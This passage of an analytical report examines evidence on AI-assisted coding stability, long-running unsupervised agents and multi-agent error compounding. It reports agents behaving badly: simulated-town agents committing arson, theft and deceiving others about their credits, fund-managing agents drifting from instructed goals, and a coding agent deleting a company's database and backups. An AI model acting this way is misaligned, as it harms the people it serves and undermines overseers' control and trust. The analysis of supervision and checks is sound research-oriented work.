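Anthropic released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 at the same price. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system can either refuse it, or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never involve this fallback, according to Spokes Wiki's notes on the launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*. The notes describe the announcement's benchmark claims as "narrative, not numeric", so the announcement gives no difference in scores for the June pair.

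The fallback affects some users more than others, which the share of sessions doesn't show. Most biomedical questions go to Opus 4.8, so a medical researcher may encounter the fallback every day. Suppose the unrestricted model answers 80% of questions correctly in every field, and Opus 4.8 answers 60% of biology questions correctly. If a tenth of a general test is biology and all of those questions go to Opus 4.8, the safeguarded version scores 78%, 2 points lower than the unrestricted model, but it scores 20 points lower on a test of biology alone.

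## Does AI-assisted software development gain speed at the cost of stability?

AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code that developers write, but the number of releases has grown much less. Google's surveys also link the tools to less stable software, although a detailed study of one company found no rise in the share of changes that developers undid.

Software is the best-measured case because programmers' tools record most of the work. Version-control systems store every change with its author and time. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes join the main code, and the system records who reviewed each one and how long the review took. Many companies also log the failures that reach users. Researchers can therefore compare the same developers before and after they start using AI. Most software failures are outages or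 faulty features, not safety disasters, but they show what can happen when a company speeds up its work more than its checks.

### The DORA surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software professionals every year. It traditionally measured speed, which it calls throughput, by how often a team releases changes and how long each change takes to be released. It measured stability by the change failure rate (the share of changes that cause a failure) and the time a team needs to restore service afterwards.

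In these surveys, the teams that released most often also did well on stability. Many people in the industry concluded that speed makes software more stable, but good management could explain both. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) also casts doubt on that conclusion by noting that the change failure rate never fitted well with the other three measures. In 2024 DORA reclassified recovery time as a measure of throughput and added the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to problems in production. A team that can release a feature quickly can also release a repair quickly, so the older finding may partly have been a correlation between two measures of speed.

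DORA (2024) reports that AI adoption hurt both throughput and stability. In the 2024 survey, each 25% increase in adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. DORA's definition of stability now covers rework as well as failed changes, so the 7.2% fall doesn't mean that 7.2% more changes failed.

The throughput result reversed a year later. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 people in which greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 survey measured effects in standard deviations, so their sizes can't be compared directly with those from 2024.

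The effect on stability was probably modest. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) charts the 2025 estimates for ten outcomes on a scale that ends at 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 would move an average team from the 50th to about the 58th percentile for instability. Still, the effect on instability was the second largest of the ten, after individual effectiveness.

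People who used more AI also reported better code, which seems inconsistent with more failures. A higher volume of changes can't explain the failures alone, because the change failure rate and the rework rate are both shares of deployments. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, attributes the 2024 result to larger changes. Suppose every new line of code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure. A change of 50 lines would then fail 4.9% of the time and a change of 200 lines 18.1% of the time, even though the code is equally good.

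DORA's surveys can't establish that AI caused the instability, because they compare different people at one time and rely on self-reports. The 2025 analysis adjusts for differences in respondents' traits, environment and working practices, but a team under deadline pressure might both use more AI and test less carefully, and a survey could easily miss that.

DORA's 2026 report on return on investment adds a financial model to the 2025 survey. In one example, a company goes from 50 deployments a year with a 5% failure rate to 56 with a 6% failure rate. If each failure takes four hours to fix and an hour of downtime costs $100,000, the company loses an extra $344,000 a year. DORA calls this an "instability tax" and treats it as part of a temporary dip while companies learn to use AI. But the surveys found lower stability in both 2024 and 2025, and Google, which runs DORA and sells AI coding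 tools, has an interest in calling the problem temporary. DORA's website listed no newer report in July 2026, so the 2025 survey was then its latest annual evidence.

### The 242% figure and other vendors' data

Critics of AI coding often quote a 242% rise in production incidents per code change, a figure from Faros, which sells software for monitoring and controlling AI coding. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the rise at 242.7%, based on two years of automatically collected data from 22,000 developers. Faros compared each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use.

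Faros says that the probability of an incident has more than tripled, but explains a few lines later that the figure is a ratio, not a probability, because one change can be linked to several incidents and some incidents have nothing to do with the latest change. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* repeats the probability claim without that correction.

The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Faros's other results. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per change rose by

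1.579 / 1.162 − 1 ≈ 36%

The ratio could have risen by 242.7% only if the number of merged changes had fallen by more than half. Faros may have averaged the percentage changes of many organisations, so a few small organisations with huge increases could dominate the result. Without an explanation for the gap, the 242.7% figure is a poor measure of how much less reliable software has become.

Faros also reports that bugs per developer rose by 54%, compared with 9% in its 2025 data, and concludes that the problem is accelerating. But the two datasets cover different mixes of organisations. Faros gives this as the reason pull requests grew by 154% in the first dataset and only 51% in the second, and it could also explain the difference in bugs.

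CircleCI, another vendor, runs the automated builds and tests that many teams use before releasing code. Powell and Schmitt (2026) analyse 28.7 million runs of these builds and tests from September 2025 in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. The average project had 59% more runs a day than a year earlier, but the median team had only 4% more. The median team's runs rose by 15% on branches where developers try out new features and fell by 7% on the main branch, from which teams release software.

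Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. Powell and Schmitt blame AI-generated code, but their figures compare all code on the platform from one year to the next, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. A failed run is also different from a production failure, because the tests may have stopped a fault before it reached users. In that case, the safeguard worked and the fault only caused a delay. A typical team took 72 minutes to get its main branch working again, 13% longer than the year before.

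### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data, though from a single mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

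Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed as the baseline. In their main estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. The size of the effect remains uncertain, partly because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

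At the April 2026 level of use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 1.4 times as many reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the number of failures may still have risen.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier number, which implies that their share of all pull requests rose from about 14% to 20%. Some of these fixes may have been for old bugs, and AI tools write clearer pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to count. The researchers had no data on outages or other incidents, so they can't rule out that users experienced more of them.

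As the company doubled its output, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. Each reviewer still handled twice as many pull requests as before. The company therefore gained speed partly by replacing human review with automated review, whose quality the study did not test.

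Some of the damage from weaker human review might take years to appear, for example if nobody understands the code well enough to repair it. He et al. cite evidence on both sides. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the AI coding tool Cursor gave open-source projects a short-term increase in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. But a controlled experiment by Borg et al. found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to build on later.

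### How much of the extra code reaches users

A company that writes code faster may not deliver software much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

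Demirer and colleagues found that developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, up to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The study measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so its results concern speed and not stability.

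They explain the pattern by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two, which is a simplification for illustration, output Y depends on the quantity of code X and human effort H like this:

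Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Raising X to 2.8, the increase in code changes that Demirer and colleagues measured, raises Y only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y only to 1.26 unless people also did more reviewing and releasing.

Human review therefore slows delivery but also catches faults. A company can keep it and deliver only slightly more software, or skip some of it and gain more speed at greater risk. Automated review could ease this trade-off, but only if it catches enough of the faults that people would have caught.

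### When more failures are worth it

A company can benefit from extra speed even if its software becomes less stable. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, of which 5% fail. With AI it makes 160, of which 6% fail. Its successful changes rise from 95 to 150.4 and its failures from 5 to 9.6. That is 55.4 more successful changes and 4.6 more failures, or about 12 to 1, so the extra speed is worthwhile only if the harm from one failure is less than the value of about 12 successful changes.

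For a team that goes from N₁ changes with failure rate f₁ to N₂ changes with failure rate f₂, the break-even cost of a failure, measured in good changes, is

c = [N₂(1 − f₂) − N₁(1 − f₁)] / (N₂f₂ − N₁f₁)

The result depends on both the gain in speed and the rise in the failure rate. All these teams start with 100 changes and a 5% failure rate:

| Changes with AI | Failure rate with AI | Extra good changes | Extra failures | Break-even cost of a failure |
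|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 5% | 57.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 good changes |
| 160 | 6% | 55.4 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 160 | 8% | 52.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 130 | 6% | 27.2 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| 104 | 6% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

An increase to 130 matches the growth in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, and an increase to 104 matches the growth in runs at CircleCI's median team. Even a slight loss of stability would outweigh a speed gain as small as the median team's.

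DORA's financial example uses invented figures for a company with $100 million in revenue. Each failure costs $400,000 and each extra feature brings in about $165,000 on average, so one failure costs as much as 2.4 features bring in. With these figures, every row of the table except the last would show a net gain. A bank or a hospital could easily lose far more from each failure, and the calculation leaves out the price of the AI tools and any losses to users.

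Whether Faros's figures show a net benefit from AI depends on how failures are measured. For a team that starts with 100 changes and 5 failures, the 16.2% rise in merged changes and the 242.7% rise in the ratio would mean about 1 more good change and 15 more failures. AI would then do more harm than good for almost any team. If failures instead rose in line with Faros's monthly incidents, the team would gain 13 good changes and 3 failures, and would benefit as long as the harm from one failure was less than the value of 4.6 good changes.

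Rare disasters can reverse the result, even though a typical month has none. Suppose an ordinary failure cancels the benefit of 3 good changes, but one failure in 1,000 cancels the benefit of 10,000. The average failure then cancels the benefit of about 13 good changes, just above the break-even of 12. A team with ten failures a month would expect such a disaster only about once in eight years, and until then the extra speed would look well worth it in the team's records.

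### Practices that may protect stability

Besides automated tests and quick rollback, which can save a team time, DORA recommends releasing changes in small batches. Small batches help mainly because developers can find a fault more easily in 50 lines than in 200. They don't necessarily make faults less common. In the earlier example, a team that splits a 200-line change into four cuts its change failure rate from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the four small changes together cause about as many failures as the large one. A company that judges small batches by the change failure rate alone will overestimate how much safer they make its software.

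The evidence that these practices weaken the link between AI and instability is thin. Harvey and DeBellis report that AI benefits teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems, in which a change to one part rarely affects the others, and that teams without them gain little or nothing. This finding again comes from a survey, and teams that test well probably do many other things well, which could also explain their gains. According to Faros's account of the 2025 survey, working in small batches strengthened AI's benefits for products and reduced friction at work, but neither is a measure of how often software fails.

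Faros disputes that good practices protect a company, because it says organisations with strong engineering before AI have seen the same decline in quality as everyone else. If so, this would count against the view that a trade-off depends on how well a company is run. But Faros's two summaries give no separate figures for strong and weak organisations, and Faros has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells a remedy that both groups would need.

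CircleCI's data seem to give DORA only weak support. Runs on the main branch rose by 26% in the top 5% of teams, and Powell and Schmitt credit better testing and faster feedback. But they selected these teams by throughput, so the rise is unsurprising. He and colleagues found some support for automated checks at the company they studied, where the revert share stayed flat while automated review spread, but they had no similar company without automated review for comparison.

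A large company could test this directly by randomly assigning half of its AI-written changes to human review and half to automated review only, then comparing the failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 6%, it would need about 8,000 changes in each half. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have finished the test in less than three months.

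## Do agents get worse the longer they run unsupervised?

AI agents fail more often on long jobs than on short ones, but this can happen because small errors add up, even if the agent stays equally reliable throughout. Researchers have found deterioration mainly in older models and in agents that inherit another agent's mistakes, and nearly always in simulations. Most of their experiments don't include a supervised version of the same agent, so they can't show whether a reviewer would have prevented the decline.

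### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, one wrong step ruins the job, and no step affects the others. Its chance of completing n steps is

P = 0.99^n

which is about 37% for 100 steps. A small change in the success rate per step makes a huge difference on long jobs:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
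| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In this model, the agent's hundredth step is as likely to succeed as its first, and anyone who knows the success rate per step can forecast how many jobs will fail. A lower success rate on longer jobs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent drifts or behaves unpredictably.

An agent that corrects itself does much better. If it repairs four in five of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 82% of 100-step jobs. An outside reviewer who catches four in five errors has the same effect.

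People who warn that unsupervised systems lose a lot of working time could be right even if agents don't get worse the longer they run, because supervision can be valuable even when the failure rate is constant. Suppose an agent that runs an online shop has a 1% chance each day of getting stuck and never recovers by itself. Over 100 days without supervision, it loses an average of 37% of its working days. If someone checks it every ten days and restarts it if it's stuck, it loses about 5%.

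### What time horizons show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. If a model fails at a constant rate λ per hour of task length, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

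P(t) = e^(−λt)

If the failure rate λ is constant, the 50% horizon is 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, so the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of only 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

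A single constant failure rate for all tasks doesn't fit these figures, but the mismatch is the opposite of what deterioration would produce. An agent whose failure rate rose as it worked would complete nearly all short tasks and fail much more often on longer ones, so its two horizons would be closer together, with a ratio above 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5 instead failed 20% of 27-minute tasks, where a constant rate would predict about 6%.

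Differences in task difficulty could explain this. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.02 per hour on the easy half of its tasks and 1 per hour on the hard half. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 2 hours 53 minutes. The ratio is 0.17, even though neither failure rate changes over time. Enough variety among tasks could also hide some real deterioration, so the ratio can't show whether agents get worse the longer they run.

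METR's measure also compares different tasks, not early and late parts of one run. A task that takes a person eight hours may need knowledge that a half-hour task doesn't, and a model without that knowledge may go wrong in the first minute. To find out whether an agent gets worse as it runs, researchers have to give it equally hard work early and late in the same run.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, also warns against confusing the number of steps a task requires with the amount of text a model can take in at once or the information that stays available from one session to the next. These can vary independently. An agent might fail a long job because its software discarded an early instruction, even if the model could have handled every step. According to the survey, the software around the model often limits the length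 of task an agent can complete.

Time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. Chen and colleagues accept the measured trend but don't treat it as a law, because researchers dispute whether it extends to messier real work.

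Longer horizons are strong evidence against any fixed limit on how long an agent can work alone. In the simplest model, cutting an agent's errors from 1% of steps to 0.1% raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from 69 to 693. But longer horizons don't show that an agent's later steps are as good as its earlier ones, because an improved agent can do better than its predecessor at every point in a run and still perform worst near the end.

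### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to separate the effect of running for a long time from the effect of task difficulty. They had agents manage a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The tasks are each simple, so if an agent does them well at first and badly later, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

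Performance often deteriorated over long runs and varied widely between runs of the same model. Even models that usually made a profit had some runs in which they lost track of deliveries or orders and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up.

Backlund and Petersson's results fit the definition of degradation, since average performance fell and some runs went far worse than others, but a constant risk of getting stuck, like that of the online shop, could also produce them. Suppose 10 of 100 runs break down in the first month. If 9 of the remaining 90 break down in the second month, the risk is still 10% and the agent is no less reliable than before, even though average performance has fallen. If 20 of the 90 break down, the agent has become less reliable.

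A seller's decisions also affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer test of agents that run vending machines. One bad order in March can therefore reduce profits in June, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. The final balance, which most such tests use as their main score, doesn't show when the agent went wrong.

The original experiment used models from early 2025 or before, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often models from late 2026 fail. The test has since become more demanding. *AutoVend* describes a second version that covers a simulated year and a competitive version in which several agents each run one machine.

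### Drift from the original goal

Newer models resist drift well when they start from a clean record. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund for 30 steps with instructions to maximise profit. Meanwhile, messages from stakeholders pressed the agents to reduce emissions instead. The stocks that served one goal did not serve the other. Menon and colleagues measured drift at each step as

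D = ½ − ½ · (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. A fund with $70 million in the right stocks and $30 million in the wrong ones scores 0.3. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted. Every newer model stayed at about zero for all 30 steps, across ten runs each.

The newer models did much worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal, although both had kept to it when they started afresh. Versions that reason before they answer drifted less, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal. Only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version, where the goal changed partway through a longer run.

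The conversation history the agents inherited mattered more here than how long they ran. A company that replaces a failing agent with a better model but keeps the old history may keep the fault too. Checking the history before the handover might prevent this, but Menon and colleagues didn't test it.

Agents drifted more after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one, but part of the difference may come from the larger holdings they had built up rather than from the extra time itself. In the longer version, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they already held. If each step brought the same budget, an agent that did this for ten steps would still have 76% of its money in the wrong stocks after a 32-step first phase, compared with 62% after a 16-step one. Its score would be worse after the longer phase even if it made the same mistake.

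Unclear instructions can also make an agent appear to drift. GPT-5-mini followed the goal imperfectly until the researchers told it explicitly that the whole budget included stocks it already held. After that, it followed the goal consistently.

A second simulation shows why drift isn't the same as a loss of safety. Agents in a hospital emergency room had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pressed them to treat the sickest first. An agent that switched to treating the sickest first scored worse for drift, though many people would call its behaviour safer. Most models recovered well in this setting, even after taking over from a drifting agent. This may be because the emergency room required simpler decisions than the fund.

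### The 42% fall in *Agent Drift*

The largest figure for deterioration comes from a simulation of agents' behaviour rather than from observing real agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift lowers the success rate of multi-agent systems from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%. Rath, an independent researcher, simulated 847 business workflows based on what he took to be the typical behaviour of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. His results table labels the figures as projected.

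Other parts of the paper are less careful. The discussion says "our data shows" that short tests would miss most drift, and describes "observation windows" of up to 18 months, though those months are simulated too. Every difference in the table is highly statistically significant, but in a simulation this shows only that the result follows reliably from the assumptions.

Rath's comparison would exaggerate the effect of time even if the data were real, because it compares systems whose stability score has fallen below 0.70 with systems that have stayed above 0.85. This is like measuring how age affects health by comparing sick old people with healthy ones. The stability score also includes how often people have to intervene, so the finding that drifting systems need three times as many interventions partly follows from how the score is defined.

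Rath also projects that summarising old records, restarting unstable agents and reminding agents of their early behaviour would together reduce drift by 81.5%. All three remedies are plausible and would be easy to test on real agents, but the 81.5%, like the 42%, is not a measurement.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran agents for much longer than most experiments do. It placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. In four towns, all ten agents used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture of models. The agents had over 120 tools, kept memories and diaries, and could vote to change the town's rules. Every town started with the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception, and nobody supervised the agents.

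The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from a Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Stable government, 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Constant conflict and arson |
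| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All dead after about a week, having neglected their own survival |
| Mixture | 3 | 237 | Active politics with little agreement |

The crime counts don't include dishonesty. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, mainly agents who told others they had run out of credits when the town's accounts showed they hadn't. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases there, against 3 in the Gemini town.

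The results are better evidence of differences between models than of deterioration. The crime rate did not keep rising in either the Gemini town or the mixed town. Agents in the Gemini town committed crimes at a nearly constant rate of about 45 a day, so they behaved about as badly in the first week as in the second. In the mixed town, the total number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the agents restrained one another or because most of them had died.

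Akkil and colleagues conclude from the mixed town that a model's safety depends partly on the agents around it. The evidence that a safe model can become unsafe is weak, since the two Claude agents committed 3 crimes in 8,168 actions. A bigger change was the improvement in the Grok agents, whose crimes fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one.

The towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early behaviour could predict how a long run will end. This counts against the claim that unsupervised agents degrade unpredictably. But the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and had not recorded a forecast. The Grok town would have been a poor test of one, because it had reached its outcome by day four.

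The paper says each town ran "several times" but not how many, and it gives detailed results for only one run of each. The overall character of each town was consistent between runs, but the numbers varied. Readers therefore can't tell how often a Grok town would survive. The paper also calls the 15 days both simulated time and real time, so it's unclear how long the agents worked.

Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models, such as "Flash" and "mini" versions, to limit costs, and they warn against using the results to rank companies' best models. The towns also gave agents tools for arson and punching that no employer would supply. The researchers all work for Emergence AI, which develops AI for businesses. Angelo reports that the simulation's creators, who include the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, responded to the results by calling for "formally verified safety architectures",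 meaning safeguards mathematically proven to work. Dramatic failures help the company make that case, though the Gemini and Grok results would be striking from any source.

### Do errors become more random?

An agent can become less predictable without making more errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

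The error consists of bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. Variance's share of the error measures how random the failures are.

Suppose two coding agents each pass half of their tests on average. The first always passes test A and always fails test B, so its error of 0.5 is all bias. The second passes each test in half of its attempts. Its error is also 0.5, but half of that is variance, the random part. An engineer can learn to watch the first agent's work on B, but has to check everything the second one does.

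Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. A larger share of the error was still random in longer-than-usual attempts, though accuracy was about the same.

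That comparison doesn't prove that length makes errors more random, because confusion may be what makes a model run longer. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused randomness, that share should have risen. The models may have used some of the extra reasoning to find and correct their mistakes.

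A larger random share of error doesn't always mean more randomness. If error falls from 0.4 in an older model to 0.2 in a newer one while the random share rises from 25% to 40%, the variance falls from 0.10 to 0.08, so the newer model is more predictable in absolute terms. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones had a smaller random share on easy questions and, less clearly, a larger one on the hardest questions.

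The experiment confirmed that averaging answers reduces random errors, with ten answers cutting variance to about a tenth. An agent can't average payments it has already sent, but it could draft a payment ten times and compare the drafts before sending one, which amounts to an automated check.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide the broadest evidence on whether agents are becoming more predictable. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, and ran each task five times. One of their twelve measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task:

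C = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Recent models are better at estimating how often they will succeed overall, but on the general tasks they are no better at telling which attempts have failed. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning could still change the outcome.

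The most recent models broke the customer service rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues used another language model to judge these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Their results support the claim that agents are hard to predict, but not that they become harder to predict the longer they run. The researchers repeated each task from a fresh start and didn't keep agents working for days, so an agent could be equally inconsistent throughout a long run.

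### Is the cause time or the lack of a check?

Many failures of unsupervised agents are unrelated to how long the agent has run. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 publicly reported incidents, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Requiring a person to approve the deletion could have prevented it, but restarting the agent every few hours would have made no difference.

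Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents by how much the agent did on its own. A person took part in each of the agent's contributions in 453 incidents, and the agent took the lead in 242. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred in both groups. The counts can't show which arrangement is safer, because nobody knows how much people used each kind of system. The groups also contain different products and tasks, from chatbots to coding agents.

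Supervision can also deteriorate. In some of the incidents, people stopped paying attention while the system still seemed to work well. Wang and colleagues also cite older research on automation, which found that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. Results could therefore get worse over a long supervised run because the reviewer gets worse, even if the agent stays the same.

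The experiments with the investment fund and the simulated towns had no supervised version, so they can't separate these causes. Suppose researchers did add one, and counted how many of 100 equally hard tasks the agent completed correctly early and late in a run:

| | First hour | Tenth hour |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90 | 70 |
| With a reviewer, if review prevents the decline | 95 | 93 |
| With a reviewer, if it does not | 95 | 75 |

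In the last row, the reviewer adds five correct tasks in each hour, but the agent still gets 20 fewer right in the later hour than in the earlier one. Review would then be useful, but it wouldn't prevent the decline over a long run, and the operator might do better to restart the agent.

Researchers would need about 1,250 late tasks in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy. They would need more if tasks in the same run tend to fail together. They would also have to count the tasks completed per hour, because a reviewer who raises accuracy from 70% to 93% but halves the agent's speed reduces the number of correct tasks per hour by about a third.

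## Do errors multiply when unchecked agents are added?

Errors multiply when a result is right only if every agent gets its part right. If several agents attempt the same job and there is a reliable way to pick the best attempt, adding agents makes failure less likely. In one large experiment, groups of agents performed from 70% worse to 81% better than a single agent, depending mainly on the task. Groups with a check usually did better than groups without one.

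### How errors add up across agents

Suppose ten agents each handle one part of a job, each makes an error 5% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, they add up across agents as they do across one agent's steps, and the share of results that fail is

F = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))^n

where e is each agent's error rate, c is the share of errors that a checker catches and corrects, and n is the number of agents. Without a checker, 40% of results fail, eight times as many as with one agent doing one part. A checker that catches 80% of errors cuts this to about 10%. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agents may overlook the same mistakes. If it catches only 40% of them, 26% of results fail.

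| Agents | No checker | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 60% |

Failures still rise with the number of agents in every column. With the better checker, a group of thirty agents does about as well as an unchecked group of six.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 80% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both, and ten agents then fail 2% of the time. If both checkers miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the ten agents still fail 10% of the time.

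Adding agents can reduce errors instead of multiplying them when the agents do the same job and vote. If three agents have independent 5% error rates, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If they always fail on the same cases, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if a system always outputs one of its models' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong. Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated, but this doesn't determine β. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three get the first question right, and two fail on each of the others. In another, all three get the first question wrong, and one fails on each of the others. Every pair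 of models shares exactly one wrong answer in both cases, so the correlations are identical. But a judge that picks a right answer whenever a model gives one would get all four questions right in the first case and only three in the second.

### The Google and MIT experiment

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations. Each configuration combined a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with a test and one of five architectures, or ways of organising agents. Every architecture had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so an agent in a group had less computing power than an agent working alone.

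In an independent group, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised group, a coordinator divides the task among three agents and checks what they return. The agents in a decentralised group debate over several rounds, and a hybrid group has a coordinator and also lets agents message one another.

| Test | Single agent's success rate | Independent group, relative change | Centralised group, relative change |
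|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

The independent group did worse than the centralised one on five of the six tests. It still beat the single agent by a wide margin in financial analysis, where agents can research different sources at the same time. The results in the last two rows are less certain because Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration on those tests.

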